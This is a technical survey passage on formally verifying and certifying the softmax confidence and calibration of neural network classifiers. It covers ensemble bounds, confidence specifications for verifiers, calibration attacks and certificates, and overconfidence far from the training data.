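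They then applied the bounds to ensembles that average probabilities. For these ensembles, a positive mean logit margin does not even guarantee the class. They trained one ensemble of five networks on MNIST and another on CIFAR-10, and used 100 test images for each. For each image, they bounded the highest negative log-likelihood in the perturbation region. The negative log-likelihood is −ln p, where p is the probability the ensemble gives to the correct class, so lower values are better. The table shows the averages for perturbations of up to 4/256 per pixel value.

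| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Score without perturbation | 0.105 | 1.538 |
| Worst case, linear bounds | 0.726 | 3.087 |
| Worst case, exponential-reciprocal lower bound | 0.697 | 2.940 |
| Worst case, log-sum-exp lower bound | 0.690 | 3.013 |

The last two rows use the log-sum-exp upper bound because the solver did not converge with the exponential-reciprocal bound. When the results are converted back to probabilities, the MNIST ensemble gives the correct class a geometric mean of 0.90 on the original images. On the perturbed images, the best bounds guarantee 0.50 and the linear bounds guarantee 0.48.

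This improvement of about 5% in the score took more than eight times as long as the linear bounds, about 92 seconds per MNIST image instead of 10.9. Wei and colleagues used a general-purpose solver and treat the times only as evidence that the problems are solvable. The rise from 0.105 to 0.690 also does not prove that the ensemble is that much weaker, because all the versions used Ehlers's triangles for the hidden layers. Some of the rise may come from slack in the triangles instead of a real loss of confidence.

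### Upper bounds are easier than lower bounds

Branch-and-bound can keep splitting the input region until the sign of every ReLU's input is fixed on each piece. Each piece is a polytope, a shape with flat sides, on which every logit is a linear function of the input. Checking argmax robustness on a piece takes K − 1 linear programs, one for each margin. The difficulty of checking a confidence bound depends on whether it is an upper or a lower bound.

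To prove that the confidence stays below t, the verifier maximises ln p_y and checks that the maximum is below ln t. Since ln p_y is concave in the logits and the logits are linear in the input, ln p_y is also concave in the input. Maximising a concave function over a polytope is a convex problem, which standard solvers can solve efficiently.

To prove that the confidence stays above t, the verifier must minimise the same concave function, which is not a convex problem. The minimum lies at a corner of the polytope, but there can be too many corners to check. A box of perturbations around a CIFAR-10 image has 2^3072 corners.

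A linear classifier with one input shows the difference. Let its margins be

m_2 = 2 − x and m_3 = 2 + x, with x between −1 and 1.5.

The confidence has a single peak of 0.787 at x = 0, and a solver that always moves uphill reaches it from any starting point. A solver that moves downhill from x = −0.5 stops at x = −1, where the confidence is 0.705. The true minimum is 0.611, at x = 1.5. Checking both corners works here, but this doesn't scale to images with thousands of pixels.

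The smallest margin is also a concave function of the input, but it avoids this problem because a verifier can minimise each margin separately and take the smallest result. Softmax adds the rivals' exponentials together, so treating the rivals separately loses precision, as it did for the bound of 0.576. With only two classes there is a single margin, and one linear program is enough in either direction.

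All of this applies within one linear piece of the network. Across the whole network, even an upper bound on confidence may require searching over many combinations of ReLU signs.

Upper bounds are useful when a classifier should be unsure, for example when it receives an image unlike any in its training data. In *Make Sure You're Unsure*, Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues (2021) certified such bounds for networks that draw their weights from a probability distribution and for networks that switch off neurons at random. In both cases the reported probability is an average over the random choices, so the verifier has to bound the average of the softmax outputs.

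Their method gives each layer its own small optimisation problem and adds penalties for disagreement between neighbouring layers. This is a form of the duality that Wong and Kolter used. Any choice of penalties gives a valid upper bound, so the program can adjust them to tighten the bound. The penalties can be functions of a layer's values, not just fixed weights, which is how the method handles random layers.

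The last of these problems is to maximise a softmax output minus a linear penalty when each logit has a known range. Berrada and colleagues proved that this can be solved exactly in time proportional to 3^K, where K is the number of classes. Ten classes give 59,049 cases, which a cluster of processors can check in parallel within milliseconds, but with a thousand classes the number of cases has 478 digits.

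They tested whether a confidence threshold could separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones after an attacker had perturbed the unfamiliar ones. They measured this by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a random familiar image gets a higher confidence than a random unfamiliar one. Random guessing gives 50%. The network had 256 neurons and was trained on handwritten digits, with letters as the unfamiliar images and ε = 0.01. They proved an AUC of at least 65.0%, compared with 55.4% from bound propagation alone. An actual attack reduced the AUC to 86.9%.

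For a much larger network trained on CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar images and ε = 0.001, bound propagation guaranteed nothing and their method guaranteed 29.5%. The detector still scored 67.4% under the attack, so the true worst case lies between 29.5% and 67.4%. A guarantee below 50% doesn't show that the detector is better than guessing.

### Rewriting confidence as linear conditions

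Most leading verifiers accept only linear conditions on the logits, so Afzal and colleagues defined a small grammar for writing confidence properties and a way to translate those properties for existing tools. A property can use "and" and "or" to combine any number of linear inequalities between logits and comparisons between one class's confidence and a constant.

They can express strong robustness, which requires that if the original input has a confidence of at least τ_1, every input in the region keeps the same class with a confidence above a lower threshold τ_2. The ship whose confidence fell from 96.17% to 22.21% violates this property for τ_2 = 30%, although its class never changed. They can also express smoothness, which requires the confidence in the original class to stay within τ of its original value C.

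The translation replaces each confidence comparison by one of the gap thresholds derived earlier, always choosing the one that guarantees the comparison:

- p_y > c becomes "every margin exceeds ln((K − 1)c/(1 − c))".
- p_y < c becomes "some margin is below ln(c/(1 − c))".

The linear conditions imply the original property, but the property can hold even when they fail. For strong robustness with ten classes and τ_2 = 30%, every margin has to exceed 1.35. An input where one margin falls short can still have a confidence as high as 79.4%. To find out whether such an input is a real counterexample, one has to run the network on it and compute the softmax.

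Further splitting cannot recover this loss. In the example network, a threshold of 0.6 requires margins above 1.10. At x = 1 the smallest margin is 1, so the linear condition is false, even though the confidence there is 0.665. Using this condition, even a complete verifier cannot prove a threshold of 0.576 or higher. Bounding the margins and applying the formula also gave 0.576 at first, but one split raised it to 0.665. That method uses the size of every margin, whereas the linear condition requires the same minimum for each.

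The translation into margins can work worse for smoothness, because smoothness needs both a lower and an upper bound. With ten classes, an original confidence of 90% and τ = 5 percentage points, the lower bound of 85% requires every margin to exceed 3.93, and the upper bound of 95% requires some margin to be below 2.94. No logits satisfy both, so the translated property is false even if the perturbation has no effect. With τ = 10 points, the upper bound is 100% and needs no check, so the conflict disappears.

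### Adding the conditions as layers

Some of these properties combine conditions with both "and" and "or". Afzal and colleagues encode the whole formula as extra ReLU layers with a single output, so a verifier only has to compare one number with a constant. Conditions joined only by "and" are easy to encode. If each has the form E_i ≤ 0, where E_i is linear in the logits, the sum of ReLU(E_i) is 0 exactly when all the conditions hold.

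Nested formulas are harder because an "and" outputs a small value when it is true, while an "or" built from the same kind of sum outputs a large one. Subtracting each value from a constant before passing it on solves this by turning small values into large ones. The following construction uses a small positive number η and applies to a counterexample formula that joins several groups with "or", where each group contains two conditions joined by "and".

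1. Each condition E ≤ 0 becomes the value η − E, which is at least η exactly when the condition holds.
2. Each "and" subtracts its two values from 1.5η, applies a ReLU to each result and adds them. If both conditions hold, each ReLU outputs at most 0.5η, so the sum is at most η.
3. The "or" subtracts the sum for each group from 2η, applies a ReLU to each result and adds them. If at least one group holds, the total is at least η.

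Any real counterexample therefore gives a final output of η or more. If the verifier proves that the output stays below η throughout the region, there is no counterexample.

The reverse is not guaranteed, because two groups that both narrowly fail can together look like a counterexample. If their sums are 1.4η each, they contribute 0.6η each to the last step, for a total of 1.2η. Afzal and colleagues proved that, for formulas of this shape, such a false alarm satisfies every condition in at least one group to within 2η. They set η to 0.0001 and saw no false alarms from the layers in their experiments. The error in the confidence thresholds is separate and can be much larger. The number of added neurons grows only in proportion to the length of the formula.

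They tested 8,870 problems involving confidence properties and the top-k properties described earlier. The networks ranged from 512 ReLUs to an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters, although the ImageNet problems only involved checking whether one particular rival class could win. On MNIST, they could compare the layers with a direct encoding in Marabou, a verifier that accepts more complicated constraints. Marabou did better with the layers than with the direct encoding, and α,β-CROWN with the layers did better than both. Marabou ran out of memory on many of the problems with larger networks, while α,β-CROWN solved a large share within the time limit.

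### Confidence as a condition on the input

In strong robustness, confidence is part of what the verifier has to prove. A specification can also use confidence to limit the inputs it covers. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024) did this in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* to define robustness for a whole network instead of the region around one input.

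Without such a limit, no useful classifier with continuous inputs can be globally robust, because two inputs on opposite sides of a decision boundary can be arbitrarily close and still get different classes. Athavale and colleagues therefore require only that if the network classifies x with confidence above κ, every x′ close to x gets the same class. Inputs near a boundary can still get different classes if the network's confidence on them is κ or lower. In the fairness version of this requirement, x and x′ differ in a sensitive attribute such as gender and are otherwise nearly the same.

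Because the property concerns two inputs, they give Marabou two copies of the network, one for x and one for x′. They approximate the confidence from the gap g between the top two logits. With K classes, the confidence lies between the sigmoid of g − ln(K − 1) and the sigmoid of g. (Their printed lower bound adds ln(K − 1) instead of subtracting it, which makes no difference for two classes.) They then replace the sigmoid with 35 line segments, each within 0.005 of the curve.

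The approximate confidence can differ from the real one by up to

(K − 2) / (√(K − 1) + 1)² + 2 × 0.005.

This is 0.01 for two classes but 0.51 for ten, so the method suits yes-or-no decisions best. They tested networks of at most 50 neurons on four datasets about people, such as credit applicants. For the credit network, they proved global robustness at confidences above 0.75 and found counterexamples below 0.7. They also proved that gender and age did not change its decisions at confidences above 0.5.

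A network trained on COMPAS, a dataset on defendants' risk of reoffending, did worse. Changing the gender could change the decision at every confidence level they tried. For ethnicity, they found counterexamples at a threshold of 0.99 and reported a proof at 0.999, which took almost three hours. That proof is weak at best, since few inputs may reach that confidence. If 0.999 is the threshold for the approximate confidence, the proof doesn't apply to the real network, because the approximation error of 0.01 is larger than the distance from 0.999 to 1.

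### Comparing two networks

Developers often prune a network, removing some of its weights to make it faster. Teuber, Kern and Janzen (2025), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, asked whether the pruned network assigns the same class as the original wherever the original has a confidence of at least δ. Pruning nearly always changes some decisions, so the two networks rarely agree on every input in a large region, but they may still agree on every input that the original classifies with high confidence.

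A confidence of at least δ implies that every margin of the original network is at least

t = ln(δ/(1 − δ)).

Teuber and colleagues check all the inputs that satisfy this linear condition. Some of these inputs have a confidence below δ, which is safe because the verifier then proves more than it needs to. With ten classes, the lowest confidence the condition admits is 50% at δ = 90% and 91.7% at δ = 99%. The approximation of Athavale and colleagues has a worst-case error that does not depend on δ. The error of the linear condition never exceeds that worst case and shrinks to zero as δ approaches 1.

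VeryDiff, a tool by Teuber and colleagues, computes bounds on the difference between the original and pruned networks at every layer, as well as on each network separately. Because pruning leaves many weights similar, the bounds on the difference can be much tighter than those obtained by subtracting two separate ranges. If the original network's margin is at least t and pruning lowers it by less than t, the pruned network's margin is still positive, so the decision is unchanged. At δ = 90%, t is about 2.20. If the specification has no confidence condition, t is 0, and the argument fails if pruning could lower the margin at all. Teuber and colleagues found that bounding the difference slowed verification for such specifications.

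On networks that classify sprays of particles at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, where decisions have to be very fast, VeryDiff certified 77 queries and α,β-CROWN certified 18. On the queries that both tools solved, VeryDiff's median speedup was more than 300-fold. The comparison covered only proofs because α,β-CROWN was better at finding counterexamples in other tests.

α,β-CROWN proved some guarantee for ten of the networks. VeryDiff matched or improved on the confidence threshold in every case. For three of the ten, neither tool could prove anything below δ = 1 − 10^−7. That corresponds to a margin of 16.1, close to the point where a two-class confidence rounds to 1 in fp32, so the guarantee may cover very few inputs.

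## Why a certified class does not certify calibration

Proving that a classifier's confidence stays above 80% does not prove that at least 80% of its predictions are correct. Accuracy depends on the true labels of many inputs, whereas each certificate described so far covers a single region and doesn't need a label.

### Measuring calibration

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average distance between a classifier's confidence z and the share of predictions made with that confidence that are correct,

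ECE = the average of |P(correct | confidence = z) − z|,

taken over the confidences that the classifier gives to a population of inputs.

Few test inputs have exactly the same confidence, so researchers sort them into bins and compare the accuracy in each bin with the mean confidence. Let z_n be the confidence of prediction n, and let c_n be 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 if it is wrong. For N inputs, the estimate is

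(1/N) × the sum over all bins of |the sum of (c_n − z_n) within the bin|.

The choice of bins affects the measured calibration error, because positive and negative gaps in the same bin cancel. Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2025) warn of this dependence in *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration* and cite a proof that even unlimited data may not reveal the true error without some assumption about how accuracy varies with confidence. For two-class classifiers, they derive upper bounds on the true error by limiting how much this relationship can fluctuate, or by smoothing it with a little random noise added to the scores. These bounds apply to ordinary data, without an attacker.

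The top-label Brier score is the mean squared gap,

(1/N) × the sum of (c_n − z_n)² over all inputs.

The Brier score needs no bins and its squared errors cannot cancel, but it mixes calibration with accuracy. Suppose a classifier makes 100 predictions, all with confidence 0.6. If 60 are correct, the calibration error is 0 and the Brier score is 0.24. If all 100 are correct, the calibration error rises to 0.4, yet the Brier score improves to 0.16.

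### One region and a whole population

Suppose a verifier certifies the correct class for all 100 of those inputs. The certified accuracy is 100%, but the calibration error is still 0.4. When every prediction is correct, all the gaps are positive, so the calibration error is 1 minus the mean confidence. Temperature scaling can bring it as close as we like to 0 or, with ten classes, to 0.9, without invalidating any certificate.

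Proving bounds on the confidence for each input doesn't establish calibration either, because calibration also depends on how often the predictions are correct. A classifier whose confidence provably stays between 0.79 and 0.81 in every region is well calibrated if 80% of its predictions are correct, but badly overconfident if only 50% are.

Calibration can also get worse inside a certified region. Suppose the three-class example network receives many inputs at x = 0, and 78.7% of them belong to class 1. Its confidence there is 0.787, so it is perfectly calibrated. If an attacker moves every input to x = 1, the predictions and labels stay the same but the confidence drops to 0.665. The calibration error rises from 0 to 0.122, even though the class is certified for all x from −1 to 1.

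### Attacks that keep every predicted class

Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, designed an attack of this kind. It lowers the confidence of correct predictions and raises that of wrong ones, taking a smaller step whenever the predicted class would change. In one example, the attack made an ImageNet classifier more confident when it mislabeled a pair of binoculars as a tank than when it correctly labeled an actual tank. After the strongest attack, about 20% of that classifier's most confident predictions were wrong, although its overall accuracy was unchanged.

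Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024) extended this to four attacks in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*. Each must raise or lower the probability of either the true label or the predicted class without changing the prediction. The table gives the calibration error in percent, using bins with equal numbers of inputs. The perturbations were at most 8/255 per pixel value on CIFAR-10 and 2/255 on ImageNet, where the network was a ResNet50. Adversarial training means training on attacked images to make the predicted class more robust.

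| Attack | CIFAR-10, standard training | CIFAR-10, adversarial training | ImageNet, standard training | ImageNet, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.06 | 20.69 | 3.70 | 9.03 |
| Lower the true label | 18.79 | 23.51 | 47.23 | 11.62 |
| Raise the true label | 2.49 | 21.84 | 1.06 | 7.36 |
| Lower the predicted class | 11.87 | 25.59 | 25.17 | 13.54 |
| Raise the predicted class | 5.19 | 11.92 | 23.72 | 0.91 |

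On ImageNet, the largest increase in calibration error was from 3.70% to 47.23% with standard training, but only from 9.03% to 13.54% with adversarial training. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) suggests this is because uncertainty grows as an input approaches the boundary between two classes, and adversarial training makes it harder to push an input that far. But adversarial training doesn't guarantee good calibration. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network had a higher calibration error without any attack than the standard network had under the worst of the four attacks.

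Some of the attacks lower calibration error. Raising confidence in the predicted class reduced it from 9.03% to 0.91% for the adversarially trained ImageNet network, which suggests that the network had been underconfident. An attacker who wants to damage calibration therefore has to know whether the network is already overconfident or underconfident, or which predictions are wrong.

With the predictions fixed, there is a limit to the damage. Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, considered a classifier with K classes and accuracy q. The worst an attacker can do is to reduce the confidence of every correct prediction to 1/K and raise that of every wrong one to 1. The calibration error is then

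q(1 − 1/K) + (1 − q) = 1 − q/K.

For a ResNet with 88.1% accuracy on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, this limit is 0.991. The attack raised the calibration error from 0.052 to 0.606 without changing the accuracy. It needed only the network's scores and used a median of about 42 queries per image.

Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *The Confidence Trap* that the limit is q − 1/K if the attacker can only lower confidence. This limit increases with accuracy, because a classifier that is nearly always right has more confidence to lose. They attacked networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations. Their attack adds or removes links to the target node, and calibrating the network beforehand did not prevent it. On PubMed, a network with temperature scaling had a calibration error of 0.074 under an attack adapted from image classification and 0.135 under theirs.

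None of these attacks contradicts a class certificate, because they never change the predicted class. A guarantee against them must also bound the confidences and take the labels into account.

### Bounding the worst case for a set of inputs

Emde and colleagues start from two certificates for each input. One proves the class stays fixed for all perturbations up to radius R, and the other proves the confidence stays between a lower bound l and an upper bound u. The class certificate fixes which predictions are correct, so an attacker can change only the confidences.

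They obtained both certificates by randomized smoothing, which Jia and colleagues had used for top-k sets. Here the confidence is the network's average softmax probability over many noisy copies of the input. If that average is z and the noise has standard deviation σ, the simpler of their two confidence certificates gives

l = Φ(Φ⁻¹(z) − R/σ) and u = Φ(Φ⁻¹(z) + R/σ),

where Φ is again the standard normal distribution function. With z = 0.8 and R = σ, the confidence can lie anywhere between 0.437 and 0.967. The actual bounds are slightly wider because z is an estimate from a finite number of copies.

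A correct prediction contributes at most (1 − l)² to the Brier score, at its lowest confidence l, and a wrong one contributes at most u², at its highest confidence u. The average of these maximum contributions is an upper bound on the Brier score.

Take three inputs, with five equal bins for the calibration error:

| Prediction | Original confidence | Certified range | Worst for the Brier score | Worst for the calibration error |
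|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct | 0.90 | 0.70 to 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| B, correct | 0.65 | 0.50 to 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| C, wrong | 0.70 | 0.55 to 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The original Brier score is 0.208. The worst case is (0.3² + 0.5² + 0.75²)/3 = 0.301.

These confidences don't give the largest calibration error. A at 0.70 and C at 0.75 are both in the bin from 0.6 to 0.8, so their gaps of 0.3 and −0.75 partly cancel, and the calibration error is (0.45 + 0.5)/3 = 0.317. Raising A to 0.80 shrinks its gap to 0.2 but moves it into the next bin, where it no longer offsets C's gap, and the error rises to (0.2 + 0.5 + 0.75)/3 = 0.483.

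To find the worst calibration error, one therefore has to choose a bin for each input as well as a confidence. Emde and colleagues wrote this as a mixed-integer program. Let a_nm be 1 if input n goes into bin m and 0 otherwise, and let z_nm be the confidence it would have there, which must respect both the certified range and the limits of the bin. Each input goes into exactly one bin, and the program maximises

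(1/N) × the sum over bins m of |the sum of a_nm(c_n − z_nm) over all inputs n|.

In the example, each input can reach two bins, so there are only 8 assignments to compare. With 2,000 inputs and 15 bins, there could be up to 15^2000, too many to compare one by one. An approximate solver avoids this by letting the a_nm take fractional values at first and gradually forcing them to 0 or 1. It takes less than two minutes for 7,000 inputs.

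Emde and colleagues' solver is approximate, so it can miss the maximum and return a value that is too low, whereas a sound certificate must never be lower than the true worst case. The difference can be large, since a rival method based on gradient ascent found errors up to about 0.2 lower than their solver did, and a better solver might find still higher ones. They describe the result as an "empirical, approximate certificate".

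Loose confidence bounds can instead raise the reported calibration error, because they let the program choose confidences that no allowed perturbation produces. The reported error can therefore be above or below the true worst case. The Brier bound is affected only by this looseness, so it remains a valid upper bound as long as the certificates for the individual inputs hold.

### The certified values

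The next table gives their results on CIFAR-10 in percent, for perturbations up to a given Euclidean length (the radius). At each radius, they reported the best calibration among the models whose certified accuracy was within three percentage points of the highest. Calibration training adds ten epochs on perturbations chosen to maximise the calibration error. To separate its effect from that of longer training, they also ran ten additional epochs of ordinary adversarial training.

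| | R = 0.05 | R = 0.20 | R = 0.50 | R = 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified accuracy | 83–86 | 74–78 | 56–59 | 35–38 |
| Calibration error, adversarial training | 10.90 | 27.83 | 49.30 | 56.36 |
| Calibration error, longer adversarial training | 9.99 | 27.15 | 42.72 | 51.71 |
| Calibration error, calibration training | 10.06 | 27.22 | 42.16 | 47.08 |
| Brier score, adversarial training | 8.70 | 10.94 | 28.88 | 36.25 |
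| Brier score, calibration training | 8.82 | 10.73 | 20.94 | 24.87 |

At radius 1.00, calibration training reduced the certified calibration error by 9.3 points, but half of that reduction came from training for longer. At the two smallest radii, calibration training had almost no effect. On ImageNet, the error after adversarial training was 23.08% at radius 0.05 and 68.33% at radius 2.00, and none of the training methods tested lowered it by even 2 points.

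These figures cover only the inputs whose class could be certified at the given radius. The set of inputs therefore changes from column to column, and a low value gives no information about the inputs left out. The bound also applies to the binned estimate on this test set, so it has the problems that Ciosek and colleagues describe.

Across Emde and colleagues' models, higher certified accuracy went with better certified calibration at small radii but with worse calibration at large ones. They suggest, but did not test, that a wide gap between the top class and the runner-up makes the class easier to certify and can also make the network overconfident.

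### A bound for each confidence bin

Smoothing requires many runs of the network for every input. Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026), in *CalCErt*, proposed a cheaper method for medical image classifiers that needs no retraining. For each confidence bin k, it bounds the gap between accuracy and mean confidence under any perturbation of Euclidean length up to R by

|Â_k − P̂_k| + √(ln(2/α)/(2m_k)) + L_k R.

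The first term is the gap between accuracy and mean confidence on unperturbed images. The second comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, for m_k images and a failure probability α of 5%. In the third term, L_k is meant to limit how fast the confidence of any image in the bin can change. The bound covers only images far enough from the bin's edges to stay inside it.

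They tested it on 11 medical image datasets with Gaussian noise and four attacks, all at radius 0.1. On the eight datasets whose test images resembled the training images, the bound held in 90% to 99% of the bins for vision transformers, a type of image classifier. Two simpler methods used the error measured on perturbed validation images as the bound, which held in fewer than half of the bins.

This coverage has to be judged alongside the size of the bounds, since a bound of 1 would always hold. For the two smaller transformers, the average gap between the bound and the measured error was 0.32 to 0.50. On the three datasets whose test images differed from the training images, coverage for a ResNet-18 fell as low as 23%.

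High coverage under five kinds of perturbation doesn't prove coverage for every perturbation in the region, and neither does the derivation. Fillioux and colleagues obtain L_k by computing the gradient of the confidence at each image and taking the largest in the bin. A gradient gives the rate of change at one point, but the confidence may change much faster elsewhere in the region.

For example, suppose a two-class network has a margin of 10 − 95x, and take x = 0 with R = 0.1. The confidence at x = 0 is 0.99995 and the magnitude of its slope is 0.0043, so the estimate allows a change of only about 0.0004. But at x = 0.1 the margin is 0.5, so the predicted class is the same while the confidence has dropped by 0.378, to 0.622. Softmax is almost flat when the margin is large, so the estimate can be far too small for the most confident predictions. Taking the largest gradient in the bin may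 help in practice, but every image in the bin could lie where softmax is almost flat.

A valid constant for this region would be 22.3. Multiplying it by R gives a bound of 2.23, which is useless because confidence can't change by more than 1. Fillioux and colleagues acknowledge that their constant is a first-order approximation and call the work an exploratory first step.

The second term is also a problem. They use it to limit how far a perturbation can change the accuracy in a bin, but Hoeffding's inequality only covers the error from having a finite sample. With 1,000 images in a bin, it allows a change of 0.043, whereas an attack that made every correct prediction wrong could reduce the accuracy from 0.9 to 0. A class certificate for every image in the bin would fix this, because no allowed perturbation could then change which predictions are correct.

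## High-confidence errors that a robustness certificate does not rule out

Calibration describes the average over many predictions, but a single confident mistake can cause an accident. A robustness certificate rules out some of these mistakes. If a verifier certifies class y over a region, and y is the correct label for every input there, the classifier makes no errors in that region at any confidence. The verifier doesn't need to analyze the softmax for this, because there are no errors whose confidence it would have to bound.

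Confident errors remain possible if the certified class is wrong, if certification fails, or if the input lies outside the region.

### When the certified class is wrong

If a verifier certifies the predicted class of an unlabelled input and that prediction is wrong, the certificate proves that the network makes the same mistake throughout the region. Suppose every input between −1 and 1 to the three-class example network belongs to class 2. The verifier still certifies class 1, and the network is wrong everywhere in the region with confidence between 0.665 and 0.787. At a temperature of 0.1, its confidence in the wrong class is above 0.9999.

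A robustness certificate rules out some wrong predictions, mainly near-ties, which usually fail certification because a small perturbation can reverse them. An error with a large margin can still be certified. A classifier that abstains on every uncertified input, like Leino and Fredrikson's, may therefore still return its most confident wrong answers.

*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) gives an idea of how often certified images are misclassified. Its statistical certificate limits the probability that an image is certified and then changes class under perturbation. With that limit at 5%, the classifiers were right on 98.9% of the certified images, so about one in 90 had a stable but wrong class. The share of images certified ranged from 1.2% for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 to 63.5% for transformers on STL-10. The error rate among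 a verifier's certificates could be quite different.

### When certification fails

A counterexample from a verifier proves that the region contains an error, but the verdict is the same whether the error is a near-tie or a confident mistake. If the verifier runs out of time, the region may contain no error.

Afzal and colleagues report a CIFAR-10 network that recognised a horse with 85.64% confidence, but after a perturbation of at most 16/255 chose "deer" with 24.13%, just ahead of "horse" with 20.42%. The same network recognised an airplane with 88.87% confidence, but after a perturbation within the same limit chose "automobile" with 22.13%, ahead of "airplane" with 21.42%. The ratios of these probabilities imply that the wrong class's logit was only 0.17 higher in the first case and 0.03 higher in the second.

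The networks for German traffic signs made much more confident errors. One correctly classified an 80 km/h sign with 100% confidence, but after a perturbation of 5/255 it classified the sign as 120 km/h with 99.99% confidence. The verifier found counterexamples for 42 of the 45 traffic-sign problems and timed out on the other three.

A low-confidence counterexample doesn't show that every error in the region is low-confidence. A verifier can stop at the first counterexample it finds, and a more confident error may lie elsewhere.

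### Inputs far from the training data

A certificate for the three-class example network on [−1, 1] doesn't cover x = 10. There the logits are 32, 40 and 30, so the network predicts class 2 with about 99.96% confidence. For any positive x, its probability for class 2 is

p_2 = 1 / (1 + exp(2 − x) + exp(−x)),

which approaches 1 as x grows.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that nearly all ReLU classifiers behave this way. Such a network divides its input space into finitely many convex regions and is linear on each. Suppose we multiply an input x by a growing number α, which moves it outwards along a straight line. The line can't re-enter a convex region after leaving it, so it must eventually stay in one region for good. From then on, the logit of class k is

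z_k = α(v_k · x) + a_k,

where v_k and a_k are fixed for that region. The class with the largest v_k · x pulls ahead of the others at a constant rate, so its margins grow without limit and its confidence approaches 1.

The theorem assumes that no two classes have the same v_k in any region. Even then, it holds only for almost every direction, because two classes can tie for the largest v_k · x in exceptional directions. The example network violates that assumption, since the logits of classes 1 and 3 both rise by 3 per unit of x when x is positive. Its confidence still approaches 1 because only the fastest-growing logit has to be unique. If two classes tied for the fastest-growing logit, the confidence would level off below 1.

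The inputs must also be able to grow without limit, which pixel values can't do. Hein and colleagues therefore tested image classifiers separately. They multiplied images of random noise by α until the network's confidence reached 99.9%, then moved the result back into the valid pixel range and counted how often the confidence was still above 95%. They compared ordinary training with ACET, their method of training a network to have low confidence around noise images. (SVHN is a collection of photographed house numbers.)

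| | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median α, ordinary training | 1.5 | 28.1 | 8.1 | 9.9 |
| Median α, ACET | 3.0 × 10^15 | 49.8 | 45.3 | 9.9 |
| Above 95% as valid images, ordinary training | 98.7% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Above 95% as valid images, ACET | 0.0% | 50.2% | 3.4% | 0.0% |

Ordinary networks were also overconfident on valid images, which the theorem doesn't cover. ACET helped but could not prevent high confidence at large α.

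Temperature scaling doesn't solve the problem, because dividing the margins by a constant only slows their growth. Refusing to answer below a confidence threshold doesn't help either, since the confidence eventually exceeds any threshold below 100%. Hein and colleagues concluded that the architecture has to change. They proved that radial basis function networks, by contrast, give all classes nearly equal probability far from the training data. Each logit in these networks is computed from terms that shrink with distance from the training points, so all the logits are close to 0 at large distances.

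Hoffmann and Klein (2026), in *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression*, extended the theorem to cases where only some inputs grow. Their classifier predicts the stage of the disease from a brain scan and a date, and only the date can move far beyond the training data. The fixed inputs add a constant to each neuron in the first layer, so the original argument still applies to the growing ones. However, the parts of the vectors v_k that multiply the growing inputs must differ, while their corollary assumes only that the full vectors differ. A network whose output did not depend on the date would not become more confident as time passed. Hoffmann and Klein reduced the overconfidence by averaging predictions over many plausible sets of last-layer weights.

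*Exactness at Inference* (2026) cautions that people often overstate the scope of results showing that a ReLU network's softmax confidence approaches 1 far from the training data. The outcome also depends on what the model does with its last hidden layer. The model in *PRESCRIBE* (2025) uses the density of the training data in the space of hidden features to estimate how much data supports each prediction. Under certain conditions on the network and the density, a ReLU network's features grow without limit far from the data, and the estimated density falls to zero. This measure of support therefore also falls to zero, even though the same growth drives softmax confidence to 1.

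### Certifying low confidence on unfamiliar inputs

A verifier can prove that confidence stays low around a particular unfamiliar input. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) does this with interval arithmetic on the folded logit differences. Putting the results into the confidence formula gives the upper bound that Wei and colleagues later used as their starting point. The bound has to cover every class, because an unfamiliar image has no correct class and an attacker may raise the confidence in any class.

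Bitterwolf and colleagues also trained networks to keep this bound low on a large collection of unrelated images. One of their CIFAR-10 networks guarantees a confidence below 22.7% for every perturbation of up to 0.01 around a picture of a chimpanzee. A uniform guess would give 10%. The guarantee holds only around images for which someone has computed the bound, not everywhere far from the training data, so it doesn't solve the problem that Hein and colleagues identified.

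They computed a guaranteed AUC, the measure Berrada and colleagues used, for whole collections of unfamiliar images. On SVHN with ε = 0.03, it was at least 97.3% for all four collections they tested, and the network still classified 96.3% of house numbers correctly. In the harder case of CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar images, the guaranteed AUC was only 42.3% at ε = 0.01, for a network whose accuracy of 90.1% matched that of ordinary training.

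Low confidence on unperturbed images does not guarantee that confidence stays low when an attacker changes the pixels. One network trained on digits had a mean confidence of 27.1% on letters, compared with 91.5% for an ordinary network, and separated letters from digits with an AUC of 99.0%. But its guaranteed AUC was 3.3% when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.3.

Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, combined guarantees around chosen images with one for inputs far away. They added a small second network that estimates the probability s that an input resembles the training data. If the original classifier gives class i a probability of q_i, the combined output is

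p_i = s·q_i + (1 − s)/K.

The confidence can't exceed s + (1 − s)/K, so a verifier only has to bound s. With ten classes (K = 10), proving that s is below 0.1 limits the confidence to 19%. If s is positive, the combination also preserves the ranking of the classes, so any margin certificate for the original classifier remains valid.

The second network's last layer is restricted to negative weights so that s decreases far from the data. The last hidden layer has ReLU outputs, which are never negative. If at least one of them keeps growing as the input moves outwards, the network's output falls without limit, s approaches 0 and the confidence approaches 1/K. The proof depends on this growth, which occurred in every case checked.

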